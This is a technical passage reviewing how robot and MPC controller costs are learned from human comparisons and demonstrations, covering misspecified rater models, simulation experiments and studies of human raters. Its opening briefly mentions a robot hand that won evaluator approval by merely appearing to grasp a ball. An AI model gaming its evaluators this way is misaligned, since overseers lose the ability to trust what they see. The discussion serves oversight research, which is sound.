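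Raters can also be wrong about what happened in the clip. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a human evaluator who gave positive feedback to a robot hand that was only in front of a ball. The paper proposes modelling what evaluators believe they saw. The belief model need not be exact, as long as it is flexible enough to include the evaluators' actual beliefs as a special case.

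### Features missing from the cost

Suppose the owner of the robot vacuum cleaner dislikes noise, and the robot is louder when it drives faster. The cost function contains only distance and effort, but effort also rises with speed, so the program will account for the noise by learning a larger R. This works until the owner buys a thick carpet that muffles the motor. The robot will then keep driving slowly even though it no longer needs to.

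Tracking uncertainty about the weights does not help when every candidate cost is wrong, because the program assumes that one of them is right. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) argues that the program should also check whether any candidate is right, by measuring how well the best one explains what the person did. The paper tests this on a robot arm with demonstrations and corrections.

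Comparisons allow the same check. In the worst-moment example, the fitted model gives A a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, although the rater picks it every time. If a rater is consistent and the model predicts no better than chance, something is missing from the cost. A good fit is less informative, because effort can substitute for noise without reducing accuracy on the old floor.

### Alternatives the person had in mind

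*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger packet will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

They tested such errors with simulated demonstrations in four grid worlds containing lava. The simulated person gave the best demonstration from a limited set, and the program inferred the weights on lava and on time while assuming the person had chosen from a different set. The loss in the table is how much worse the resulting route was than the route the program would have chosen if it had known the true set. Each row averages 24 cases. "Best option" means the best one in either set.

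| Options the program assumes | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Some real ones missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Extra ones added | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Extra ones added | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some added | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors made no difference to the robot's route. The top two rows mirror each other because swapping the two sets turns any case of one into a case of the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss over both kinds is zero if the person would give the same demonstration from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as its swapped version. A single error of either kind can still do harm. The results also don't show that adding extra options helps, because the gain of 0.04 is much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.49.

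A few extreme cases, with losses of up to 24.7, produced the high mean in the bottom row. Suppose a person can choose between two routes, one crossing five squares of lava and the other six, and takes the five-square route. If the program assumes that the alternatives crossed two squares and none, the person seems to have picked the worst option, and the program infers that they like lava. This can't happen if the program also includes the six-square route, because the person's choice is then better than at least one alternative. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. They chose the sets of options at random, which real people don't do, so the averages are weak evidence of how often the extreme cases would arise in practice.

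Another experiment tested a realistic bias. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the program modeled the person as also considering a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. Including this one extra route caused a loss of 0.67.

Comparisons mostly avoid this problem, because the rater's only options are the two clips on the screen. The problem partly returns if raters judge by regret, since their answers then also depend on what they think the machine could do after the clips end.

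### A wrong planner, discount factor or machine model

Suppose the wheels of the vacuum cleaner slip, so that it covers only a fraction $b$ of the distance it commands. Its controller accounts for this and plans one step ahead, with a weight $w$ on the squared distance left and a weight of 1 on squared effort. It then commands a fraction

$$g=\frac{wb}{1+wb^2}$$

of the remaining distance. A program that watches the controller but doesn't know about the slip will infer a weight of $g/(1-g)$. If the true weight is 4, it infers 5.6 when 10 per cent of the motion is lost and 4.1 when 1 per cent is lost. The error can be larger than the slip, but it shrinks as the slip does.

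Giving the cost function more freedom does not necessarily reduce the error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (they rank all policies identically) to 1 (they rank them in opposite orders). Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that if the program's discount factor differs at all from the demonstrator's, the distance cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. This holds for all three standard models of demonstrators and in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

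To see why, suppose a robot can go to its dock directly or through the kitchen. Add 990 to the reward for entering the kitchen and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the next step, from the kitchen to the dock. A demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.99 values the change at

$$990-0.99\times 1000=0,$$

and so behaves the same with or without it. At 0.98 the change is worth 10, which may be enough to make the kitchen the better route. A program that assumes 0.98 sees the same demonstrations in both cases, so it can't be right about both. However close the two discount factors are, large enough additions will have this effect.

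Skalse and Abate prove the same for wrong dynamics. In one of their examples, an attempt to step right on a slippery grid leads right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Both give 1 on average, so demonstrations on the slippery grid can't distinguish them. On a dry grid, where every step goes straight, the first function still gives 1 for stepping right, but the second gives −1.

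Neither construction works with the usual quadratic cost. Its few weights can't represent large rewards that cancel, and it doesn't depend on where a step happens to land. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid their negative results, but point out that the true reward function must be among them.

If a program can measure the states in a clip, it can learn from comparisons by adding up the costs within the clip, without a discount factor or a model of the machine. Otherwise it has to estimate the states with a model. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) bounds the error in the learned reward when that model is inexact. One part of the bound shrinks as people give more answers, one comes from the penalty on large weights, and one comes from the model's error and remains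 however many answers people give.

Their guarantee requires the machine to forget its past quickly. Let $\kappa_P$ be the smallest overlap between the distributions of next states when the same action starts from two different states, and $\kappa_\Phi$ the corresponding overlap for sensor readings. The condition is

$$(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi)<1.$$

If a machine moves predictably from different states to different places, $\kappa_P$ is zero and the condition fails. Most robot arms come close to moving this way, so the theorem probably does not apply to them.

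A rater's preferences can depend on what they believe the planner can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes two clips of a car, one taking a short road along a cliff and the other a long road inland. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and a car trained on that answer may drive off the edge. Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should judge by what the trained machine will be able to do. In a study with people, they found that changing raters' beliefs about its abilities changed their preferences. So a rater who thinks a three-step MPC planner looks far ahead may favour positions from which it can't recover.

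### Whether small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a nearly correct model of a demonstrator can still give a reward far from the true one. Their first theorem is that, if actions are continuous, then for any assumed model and any set of demonstrations there is a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the model in every state but whose true reward is far from the inferred one.

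In Hong and colleagues' illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter $\theta$ determines whether high or low numbers earn more. From one choice close to 1, the program infers that $\theta$ is near 1. In fact $\theta$ is near 0, and people with such a low $\theta$ are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a minute interval around the one observed. If the interval is a trillionth wide, even these people land in it only about once in 1,700 tries. The theorem therefore depends on the model being wrong exactly where the observed choice falls, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. It does not carry over directly to comparisons, which have only two possible answers and so no such interval.

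The guarantee in their second theorem requires that the data determine the reward parameters $\theta$ and that the probability of each action be strongly log-concave in $\theta$. Roughly, once an action starts to become less likely as a parameter increases, it must not become more likely again. This condition can fail in simple tasks. In their three-by-three grid, going up is optimal when $\theta$ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

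With unlimited data, the guarantee takes two lines to prove, and only the assumed model has to be log-concave. Let $D(\theta)$ be the average KL divergence between the person's true choice probabilities and the model's. The fitted $\hat\theta$ minimises $D$. If $D$ curves upwards everywhere with a curvature of at least $c$, then for the true $\theta^*$

$$\frac c2\,\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le D(\theta^*)-D(\hat\theta)\le D(\theta^*).$$

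The squared error is therefore at most $2/c$ times the error in the model of the person.

This argument also works for comparisons. The logistic loss always curves upwards when the cost is linear in its weights, and $c$ is positive if the weights are bounded and the pairs of clips differ in every direction. Suppose there is one weight with a true value of 1, and the clips differ by one unit. The model predicts that the rater picks the better clip 73 per cent of the time. If the real figure is 79 per cent, the program learns a weight of 1.32. For weights between 0 and 2, the bound on the error is 0.42.

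The guarantee is weaker when raters rarely make mistakes, because the curve relating log-odds to choice probability is then nearly flat. Changing the probability of a correct choice from 99 to 99.9 per cent hardly affects the KL divergence, but it raises the log-odds from 4.6 to 6.9. If a rater judges each trajectory by its worst moment, no weight on the summed cost comes close to matching the rater's true choices, so the bound gives no guarantee.

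Hong and colleagues tested the guarantee on demonstrations. In three grid worlds, the simulated demonstrators underestimated how often they would slip or gave too little weight to the future. In Lunar Lander, they misjudged the engines or were still learning. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the program's model of the demonstrator became more accurate. The same happened with data from ten people, who tended to crash because they did not allow for gravity. For these data, the researchers changed the model in steps from near-optimal play to a policy that imitated the ten people. The error was bound to be small at the last step, because the model then matched the source of the data, but it also fell without jumps before that.

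*Human irrationality* (2021) reports experiments in which treating a systematically irrational demonstrator as noisy can be worse than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the initial guess. But with the right model of the demonstrator, an irrational demonstrator can reveal more than a rational one.

### Which demonstrators the standard models tolerate

The long version of Skalse and Abate's analysis identifies the demonstrators that each standard model can handle despite not describing them exactly. The table assumes the discount factor and the dynamics are correct.

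| Assumed demonstrator | Still gives the right optimal behaviour for | Still ranks all policies correctly for |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | No other demonstrator | No other demonstrator |
| Boltzmann-rational: chances grow exponentially with an action's long-run value | Anyone who sometimes takes every action and most often takes the best ones | Anyone who differs only in noise level |
| Maximal causal entropy: maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness | No simple description | Anyone who differs only in noise level |

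The Boltzmann-rational model is very robust to errors in its assumptions about the rater if only the best behaviour matters. The closest result for comparisons is Knox and colleagues' regret theorem, which holds for any rater who picks the clip with lower regret more than half the time.

Assuming the wrong noise level only rescales the learned reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the expert is twice as consistent as assumed, the learned reward is twice as large. For an MPC planner, this rescaling is harmless unless the engineer adds a handwritten term of fixed size, such as a collision penalty.

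In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), by contrast, assuming too little noise made the inferred reward worse when the demonstrators were short-sighted. Their mistakes were systematic, so rescaling the reward could not explain them. A program that assumes little noise treats each mistake as strong evidence about what the person wants, and assuming more noise reduces the resulting error in the inferred reward.

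### Why the theorems and the experiments can both be right

Skalse and Abate's theorems concern the worst case, so a model fails their test if even one reward function causes trouble, though the program might do well with nearly all others. Hong and colleagues' experiments had only one unknown number, such as the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad, so rewards of 990 and −1,000 that cancel could not arise.

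Hong and colleagues also measure error differently from Skalse and Abate. They use the squared distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that this distance is small between a tiny reward function and its negation, which call for opposite behaviour, and large between a reward function and ten times itself, which call for the same behaviour. By their own measure, no model whose predictions vary continuously with the reward is safe against even tiny errors. One reason is that some demonstrators may be almost indifferent. If someone goes left 50.1 per cent of the time because they slightly prefer it, a model that is off by 0.2 percentage points can infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate's measure counts this as the largest possible error, although the person would barely mind it.

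An MPC cost with a dozen weights is closer to the setting of the experiments, while a neural network that can represent almost any cost is closer to that of the theorems. But with few weights, the true cost is more likely to be one the program can't learn, as it was for the rater who judged by the worst moment. In that example, adding one weight on the largest violation would fix the fit without letting the program learn huge rewards that cancel.

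## Simulation experiments that learn a controller's cost from comparisons

The identifiability theorems mostly assume unlimited answers, but an engineer may get only a few dozen. Most experiments that test how much can be learned from so few answers simulate the machine, and usually the rater too. A simulated rater is a formula that the researchers know but don't give to the learning program.

### Searching over controller settings

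An engineer can use comparisons to tune a controller without learning a cost for trajectories. In *Preference-based MPC calibration*, Zhu, Bemporad and Piga (2020) let a program choose the controller's settings, such as its horizon and weights, and Zhu judged which of two simulated runs was better.

The program, GLISp, maintains an estimate $\hat J(\theta)$ of how bad each combination of settings $\theta$ is. After every answer, it refits the estimate so that the preferred settings score lower than the rejected ones by a small margin, with some allowance for inconsistent answers. It then tries the settings that minimise

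$$\frac{\hat J(\theta)}{\Delta\hat J}-\delta z(\theta).$$

Here $\Delta\hat J$ is the range of the estimate over the settings tried so far, and $z(\theta)$ grows with distance from those settings. A larger $\delta$ makes the program explore more. The person compares each new run with the best one so far.

In one test, the controller had to lower the concentration of a chemical in a reactor within two simulated days. After 50 runs and 49 comparisons, the program chose a horizon of 26 steps of 0.31 hours each. Zhu and colleagues then wrote a numerical score for the same task and used a program to minimise it, again in 50 runs. This gave 26 steps of 0.25 hours, and the controller behaved similarly. But writing the score took several rounds of trial and error, which the 50 runs don't include.

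In the other test, a car had to keep its lane and overtake a slower vehicle. Zhu and colleagues had failed to find a suitable score for this task, yet 49 comparisons produced a controller that they considered satisfactory. This shows that the method can work, but not how well it would work for other people, because Zhu helped develop it, followed a written list of criteria, and could see each controller's settings and computing time on screen.

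In *C-GLISp*, Zhu, Piga and Bemporad (2021) returned to the driving task and also asked the rater, again Zhu, whether each run was feasible and satisfactory. This search ended with a horizon of 23 steps instead of 16 and a penalty on steering changes at least a hundred times smaller. The difference suggests that very different settings can satisfy the same person, although the criteria had changed slightly.

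The extra questions raised the number of runs that ended with a feasible solution from 66 to 96 out of 100 on the hardest of three mathematical test problems, where a formula gave the answers. However, the typical feasible solution was further from the optimum because the program spent more of its trials looking for feasible regions.

In the driving task, the rater saw all 15 seconds of each run, although the first tuned controller planned only 1.4 seconds ahead. The rater's answers therefore reflected the effects of replanning, and the planning horizon was one of the settings being compared. This avoids much of the trouble caused when raters judge a different stretch of behaviour from the one the planner optimizes. But $\hat J$ scores settings, not trajectories, so it can't guide a planner on a different machine, and every new question requires another run.

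Those runs take a lot of time with a real passenger. In *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026) tuned five weights that penalise acceleration and jerk in a car's trajectory planner. To reduce the number of runs, they started from a rough numerical guess that passengers prefer speeds similar to those recorded from a range of human drivers. After 100 simulated evaluations of this guess, their program had weights about as good as those a search using only comparisons found after 10 to 15 questions.

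The simulated passenger was also a formula, which selected whichever run more closely resembled one particular person's driving. The head start could be smaller with real passengers, because the guess was also based on resemblance to human driving, and real passengers may not want a car to drive as people do. Theiner and colleagues simulated the passenger because measuring how far the chosen weights fell short of the best possible ones requires knowing the true objective.

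### Using the learned score as the planner's cost

Krupa and colleagues use the logistic preference model to fit a score for trajectories to the rater's comparisons. The MPC controller then minimises this score directly over its possible plans. If the score matches the rater's preferences perfectly, the rater would like no other feasible plan better than the one the controller chooses. However, the controller carries out only the first step of each plan, so this argument does not cover the whole trajectory it follows.

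They tested the method on a simulated row of three masses connected by springs, with a motor pushing each of the outer two. The controller had to bring all three masses to rest at their target positions. The experiment had four stages:

1. Krupa and colleagues generated 50 trajectories, each from its own random starting state and with its own randomly chosen controller.
2. A hidden formula compared pairs of these trajectories. It added up a quadratic cost over ten steps, with weights of 40 on positions, 5 on velocities and 0.2 on forces, and preferred the lower total.
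3. The program fitted a quadratic cost with unknown matrices Q and R to the answers.
4. An MPC controller with a ten-step horizon used the fitted cost from 200 new starting states, for 30 steps each.

The table gives the share of 500 test pairs for which each cost predicted the formula's answer. It also gives the mean cost of the 30-step runs under the hidden weights, relative to a controller that plans with those weights.

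| Cost used by the planner | Accuracy on test pairs | Mean closed-loop cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights | – | 1.00 |
| Random weights | 82.6% | 1.83 |
| Learned from 20 labels | 92.0% | 1.36 |
| Learned from 60 labels | 94.8% | 1.11 |
| Learned from 100 labels | 95.0% | 1.23 |
| Learned from 400 labels | 99.4% | 1.04 |
| Learned from 1,000 labels | 99.8% | 1.01 |

With 1,000 labels, the controller handles the masses almost as well using the learned cost as it does using the hidden one. Even 20 labels remove more than half of the extra cost caused by random weights.

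The program achieved this without recovering the hidden weights. Q has 21 unknown entries and R has three, so 20 yes-or-no answers cannot determine them. The hidden matrices were diagonal, while the learned ones typically had large entries off the diagonal. The highest cost across the 200 runs was slightly lower with the cost function learned from 1,000 labels (4.40) than with the hidden weights (4.43). This is possible because a planner that looks ten steps ahead may not be optimal over 30 steps, even with the right weights.

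Random weights already predict 82.6 per cent of the answers, so the accuracy figures are less informative than they look. This is probably mainly because the trajectories start from different states. Suppose one robot vacuum cleaner stands still for ten seconds, 20 centimetres from its dock, while another starts a metre away and drives there perfectly. The idle robot's total cost is $10\times0.2^2\,Q=0.4Q$, while the other's distance cost is $Q$ in the first second alone. The idle robot therefore has the lower total cost whatever the weights are, so the answer provides no information about them.

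Small differences in accuracy don't reliably predict control performance either. The cost function learned from 100 labels was slightly more accurate than the one learned from 60, but its closed-loop cost was 11 per cent higher.

The method also used more answers than the label counts in the table. For each number of labels, Krupa and colleagues fitted the cost 20 times from different initial guesses and kept the fit with the highest accuracy on the 500 test pairs, so the result for 20 labels depended on 520 answers. The training and test pairs also seem to come from the same 50 trajectories. These form only 1,225 different pairs, so many test pairs were probably among the 1,000 training pairs. The closed-loop runs are better evidence because they started from new states.

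### A rater who judges settling time

In that experiment, a single quadratic cost could reproduce every answer. Krupa and colleagues then replaced the formula with one that no quadratic cost is likely to match. The new formula ranked trajectories by how soon the masses settled near their targets and broke ties in favor of the smaller peak force. The planner still used a quadratic cost, but it now had a horizon of 15 steps and no limit on force.

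| Cost used by the planner | Accuracy on test pairs | Median settling time (steps) | Longest settling time (steps) | Mean peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 83.2% | 10 | 21 | 0.52 |
| Learned from 20 labels | 90.6% | 16 | over 30 | 0.51 |
| Learned from 100 labels | 93.6% | 9 | 14 | 3.21 |
| Learned from 400 labels | 94.8% | 9 | 17 | 2.38 |
| Learned from 1,000 labels | 94.2% | 8 | 11 | 2.38 |

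With 20 labels, the program predicted the rater's answers better than random weights did but controlled the masses much worse. With more labels, its accuracy at predicting the answers stayed near 94 per cent while control improved. At 1,000 labels, the median settling time was two steps shorter than with random weights, but the peak force was more than four times as high. The motors in the earlier experiment could not exceed a force of 1, so a machine with that limit could not carry out these plans.

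This rater would accept any force to settle one step sooner, so the higher force isn't in itself a mistake. But a quadratic cost must trade speed against effort at some finite rate, and the tie-breaking answers seem to have shifted that rate in the wrong direction. When Krupa and colleagues repeated the test without the tie-breaking rule, the controller learned from 1,000 labels had a median settling time of five steps and never took more than six. The rater with the tie-breaking rule should usually prefer that controller too, since that rater always puts settling time first.

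An engineer could have noticed the problem from the training data. The rater was perfectly consistent, yet the cost learned from 1,000 labels reproduced only 95.2 per cent of them. More labels of the same kind are unlikely to close that gap.

### Choosing which pairs to show

El Hasnaouy and colleagues tried to reach the same performance with fewer questions, again using the three masses and a formula that compared trajectories by settling time. Both trajectories in each pair now began in the same state, which ruled out easy wins like the idle vacuum cleaner's.

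They began with 20 labelled pairs and added one pair in each of 20 rounds. One strategy chose from a pool of 280 unlabelled pairs, using the score

$$\left(0.5-|p-0.5|\right)(D+d).$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the rater prefers a given trajectory in the pair, $D$ is the distance to the nearest pair already labelled, and $d$ is the distance between the two trajectories. The first bracket is 0.5 when the program can't predict the answer and 0.12 when it predicts it with 88 per cent confidence. Without $d$, the program might choose two almost identical trajectories. Their costs would be nearly equal, so the answer would be hard to predict, but the program would gain little from the label and the rater would come to expect pairs that offer no real choice.

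The other strategy created new pairs of runs. In each round, the program picked a starting state far from the earlier ones, ran the latest learned controller and a randomly chosen earlier one from there, and submitted both runs for comparison. El Hasnaouy and colleagues warn that this strategy can get stuck because it doesn't deliberately explore new kinds of behaviour.

A test on 200 starting states compared both controllers with one learned from all 300 labels. The formula ranked the pool strategy's controller above the 300-label controller in 101 cases, and the controller from the strategy that created pairs above it in 98, so 40 chosen labels did about as well as 300. Mean settling time was 8.5 steps for the pool strategy, 9.6 for the strategy that created pairs, and 8.9 with 300 labels. Of the 98 wins for the strategy that created pairs, 61 were ties on settling time decided by a smaller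 peak force.

In each round, El Hasnaouy and colleagues fitted the cost twice, from different initial guesses. They then measured the settling times of both resulting controllers from ten starting states and kept the one whose longest settling time was shorter, so the selection used the hidden criterion itself. They acknowledge that in practice a person would have to compare the two controllers in each round. That would take at least 20 more answers, or 200 if the person compared runs from all ten starting states.

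### Learning how the machine moves

All these experiments gave the planner a model of the machine. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) studies a program that must learn both the model and the reward. The method, MoP-RL, first collects data on how the machine moves and fits a neural network to that data. It then learns a reward from comparisons and uses MPC to choose actions.

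The planner searches for actions with the cross-entropy method. It samples many random action sequences, predicts their outcomes with the learned model, and keeps the sequences with the highest predicted reward. It then samples new sequences similar to these and repeats the process.

Liu and colleagues also use this search to generate questions for the rater. Its early rounds produce poor plans, and its later rounds produce plans that come closer to the best under the current estimate of the reward. The program selects the pairs whose comparison should give the most information about the reward. Because the rater judges predicted motions, the program can learn that people dislike a dangerous plan without the machine carrying it out. But if the learned model that predicts these motions is wrong, the rater may be judging motions that the machine can't make.

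Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, which learns from preferences by trial and error, without a dynamics model. With 60 comparisons in a simple maze, PEBBLE needed 200 training runs to reach the goal every time, whereas MoP-RL needed 30, or 18 if it started with two demonstrations. These counts exclude 1,000 earlier runs that MoP-RL used to learn the dynamics and 150 that PEBBLE used to explore. Liu and colleagues point out that users can share one dynamics model. If they can also share PEBBLE's exploration, both methods need 1,150 runs in total for five users, and MoP-RL needs fewer for six or more.

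MoP-RL's advantage over PEBBLE was clearer when the input was only images of the maze. With 1,000 comparisons and 2,800 runs in total, MoP-RL reached the goal in 25 per cent of tests without demonstrations and 69 per cent with ten. PEBBLE never reached it, even with 8,300 runs.

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate stage of data collection by learning the dynamics, the reward and a terminal value together while the program acts. The planner adds a bonus to plans with uncertain outcomes, so that the machine tries behaviour the program can learn from. Each clip lasts ten steps, and the planner looks seven or eleven steps ahead before adding the terminal value.

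On ten simulated tasks for a robot arm, the success rate averaged 76 per cent over the course of training. A version without the bonuses or the selection of questions, which Nabail and colleagues describe as similar to MoP-RL, averaged 63 per cent. Choosing good questions seems to account for about half of this gain, since the rate fell to 69 per cent when they removed only the selection. These figures cover both MPC and a learned policy, which the robot switches to once it has used up its comparisons.

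Lengthening the horizon from seven steps to eleven raised the success rate on three tasks but lowered it on five others, in one case from 36 to 15 per cent. The drops may have occurred because errors in the learned dynamics and reward accumulate over a longer plan. Nabail and colleagues chose the horizon separately for each task, which an engineer could do only with an independent way to measure success.

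The simulator's reward function supplied all the comparisons in this experiment, from 500 for closing a door to 10,000 for using a hammer. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need almost 28 hours to make 10,000 comparisons.

### Formulas in place of raters

Krupa and colleagues and El Hasnaouy and colleagues each used a formula instead of people to label the comparisons in their experiments, although both papers describe the labels as human preferences. Liu and colleagues also used a formula, and they name the lack of a user study as a limitation.

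A formula can measure a trajectory more precisely than people can. In the settling-time experiments, the answer could depend on whether the masses came to rest at step eight or step nine. Someone watching might not notice the difference and might choose the run that looked smoother. If so, the program would learn a cost that favors smoothness, and its controller could take longer to bring the masses to rest.

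Labels computed from a formula are also always consistent with one another. If a person answered one question in ten wrongly, 20 labels would contain two errors on average. The cost that Krupa and colleagues fitted to 20 labels had 24 unknowns and reproduced every training label, so it would probably have reproduced the errors too. Liu and colleagues made their formula skip pairs with nearly equal rewards, because people find these hard to judge. This is more realistic, but it also removes the pairs on which people make most of their mistakes.

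Simulation shows whether a method works when its assumptions hold. A method that needs hundreds of faultless simulated answers will probably need more answers from people. But the formula that Krupa and colleagues used for the quadratic cost evaluated only the ten steps it was given, and the program's model of the rater did the same. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would judge only those ten steps or also consider what might happen next.

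Researchers could test these methods on people without knowing their true objective. They could show people unlabelled runs of the learned controller and of an alternative from the same starting states, and count how often they prefer each. El Hasnaouy and colleagues did a similar count over 200 starting states, using the formula instead of people to choose between the runs.

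## Studies of what people judge when they compare short clips

A simulated rater's answers depend only on what its formula includes. To find out what people consider, researchers need a task in which they can calculate both the costs inside a clip and the costs that would follow it, then check which better predicts people's answers. They also need to know what the raters want, so the main experiments begin by teaching people a set of rewards.

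### The delivery task

Knox and colleagues ran such an experiment for the paper that introduced the regret model. Their raters judged how a delivery van drove on a ten-by-ten grid. Each move cost $1 on plain road and $2 on brick. Some squares also held a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that cost $1. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and either one ended the trip. The coins never ran out, so a van could drive back and forth between two neighbouring coins and break even forever.

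Suppose one clip shows the van doing that for three moves, and another shows it driving three squares along plain road towards the destination. The van loses nothing between the coins and $3 on the road, so a rater who adds up the visible money prefers the first clip, while a rater who judges by regret prefers the second.

Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They read instructions, drove the van on practice maps and then on the real one, and compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. They could pick either clip, call the two the same or answer "can't tell", and Knox and colleagues discarded the "can't tell" answers. Then they took a quiz on the rules. Knox and colleagues excluded 58 of the 143 participants for failing the quiz and another 35 who had at some point preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 answers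 from 50 people.

They then used the true rewards to predict these answers, fitting only the overall scale. Guessing gives a mean cross-entropy loss of 0.69. Partial return reduced this to 0.62 and regret to 0.57. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. A model that gave each actual answer a probability of 56 per cent would have a loss of about 0.57. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because no model can get below 0.69 on a pair that a rater calls the same. Assuming that people sometimes answer at random, as Christiano and colleagues did, improved neither model.

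Knox and colleagues also report a simpler test that doesn't use the logistic formula. They separately examined pairs of clips whose visible totals differed by exactly $1 and pairs whose totals differed by exactly $2. Within each group, people still tended to choose the clip that did more to improve the van's prospects, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. Visible money can't explain this tendency, because the difference in totals was the same for every pair in a group.

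Knox and colleagues also fitted separate weights to the money visible in the clip, the value of the final position and the value of the starting position. With the weight on the money set to 1, the best fit was 0.94 for the final position and −0.53 for the starting position, with a loss of 0.55. Regret would require 1 and −1, and partial return would require zero for both. People therefore seem to have counted what would come after the clip almost fully, but only half corrected for a good or bad start. The incomplete correction doesn't matter if both clips start in the same state. In that case, these raters scored clips in almost the same way as an MPC planner with an accurate terminal cost scores its plans.

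### Learning to drive from the answers

Knox and colleagues then hid the rewards from a program, which learned them from the answers and computed the best way to drive under the learned rewards. With about 180 answers or more, both preference models always led to near-optimal driving, which they define as a score above 0.9 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1. With 18 to 91 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model.

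The good result for partial return depended on which clips people saw. In a first round of 1,437 answers, both clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before the end of the trip. The program based on partial return learned rewards from these answers that led to a score of −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the program based on regret scored 0.999. Partial return did badly because a constant added to the reward for every move cancels out when equally long clips are compared, so the program could not determine whether a move costs money or earns it.

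Knox and colleagues ran a second round solely to help partial return, including pairs where one trip ended before the other. When they later removed just those pairs, the score fell back to −12.7. This failure doesn't affect a planner with a fixed horizon, so the finding about how people made their choices is more relevant to MPC.

### How far the result carries

In the delivery task, people often took account of what lay beyond the clip, even when the visible total was easy to work out. They would probably do this less in other settings. Their instructions were to maximise the van's earnings, which is a goal for the whole trip, and they had just driven on the same map, so they knew where the destination was. By contrast, someone who watches a robot arm for one second may have no idea what it will do next.

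The quiz may also have favored the regret model, because it tended to remove people who don't think ahead. Two of its seven questions asked whether it can ever be good to enter a brick area or run into a roadblock, and the correct answer is yes, since a small loss now can save money later. But Knox and colleagues deliberately chose a map on which the best route is hard to find from most squares, which should put the regret model at a disadvantage.

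The researchers supplied the rewards, so the experiment can't show people's own preferences. The van's earnings are defined as a sum over moves, whereas a person judging a real motion might care most about its worst moment. A short trip across a small map also can't show how much weight people give to consequences hours later. Knox and colleagues note that people generally don't discount the future at a constant rate, so it is doubtful that any single discount factor describes raters.

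### Asking raters to judge something else

If people naturally think about the future, an engineer can use a preference model that allows for it or try to change what they judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested three ways of doing the latter, mostly with the same delivery task:

- **Showing the number.** Beside each clip, people saw either its visible total or its regret, which the screen called "opportunity cost". Nobody told them to use it.
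- **Training.** People learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised with feedback, and then compared clips. Some did so in the delivery task and others in a new task with a spaceship and different rewards.
- **Changing the question.** Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", people read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the share of answers each rule predicts correctly, first for a control group and then for the group the researchers tried to steer towards that rule.

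| Method | People per group | Visible total: control → steered | Regret: control → steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39–43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training, same task | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, new task | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

In all four control groups, regret predicted more answers than the visible total did. This supports the original finding under somewhat different conditions. The three smaller experiments used clips made mostly of random moves, rather than pairs picked because the two models disagree, and one used the spaceship.

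Showing the number had a large effect, but an engineer can't do this in practice, because calculating the number requires the cost function that the raters are supposed to reveal. It may also work less well when people have their own opinions about a motion. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot motions with each clip's total reward displayed above it, as a reference for close calls. For pairs like one illustrated in the paper, most chose the clip with the lower total, because a motion that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, so this is only an anecdote, but those volunteers were judging what they saw instead of applying a reward formula.

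Training is feasible because an engineer can teach people the rule in a toy task with known rewards, then move them to the real task. Training on the visible total carried over well to the spaceship task, but training on regret had no effect there. People trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on the visible total (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and rated themselves worse at the calculation. The researchers suspect fatigue and suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead.

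The trained groups were asked "Which path has the highest score so far?" or the equivalent question for regret, rather than simply which path they preferred. These questions have correct answers, so the high agreement shows that people can follow a rule, but not that they came to share it. In the delivery task, people also rated how often they agreed that the path the rule picked was the better one. The average rating was 4.2 out of 7 among those trained on the visible total and 6.3 among those trained on regret.

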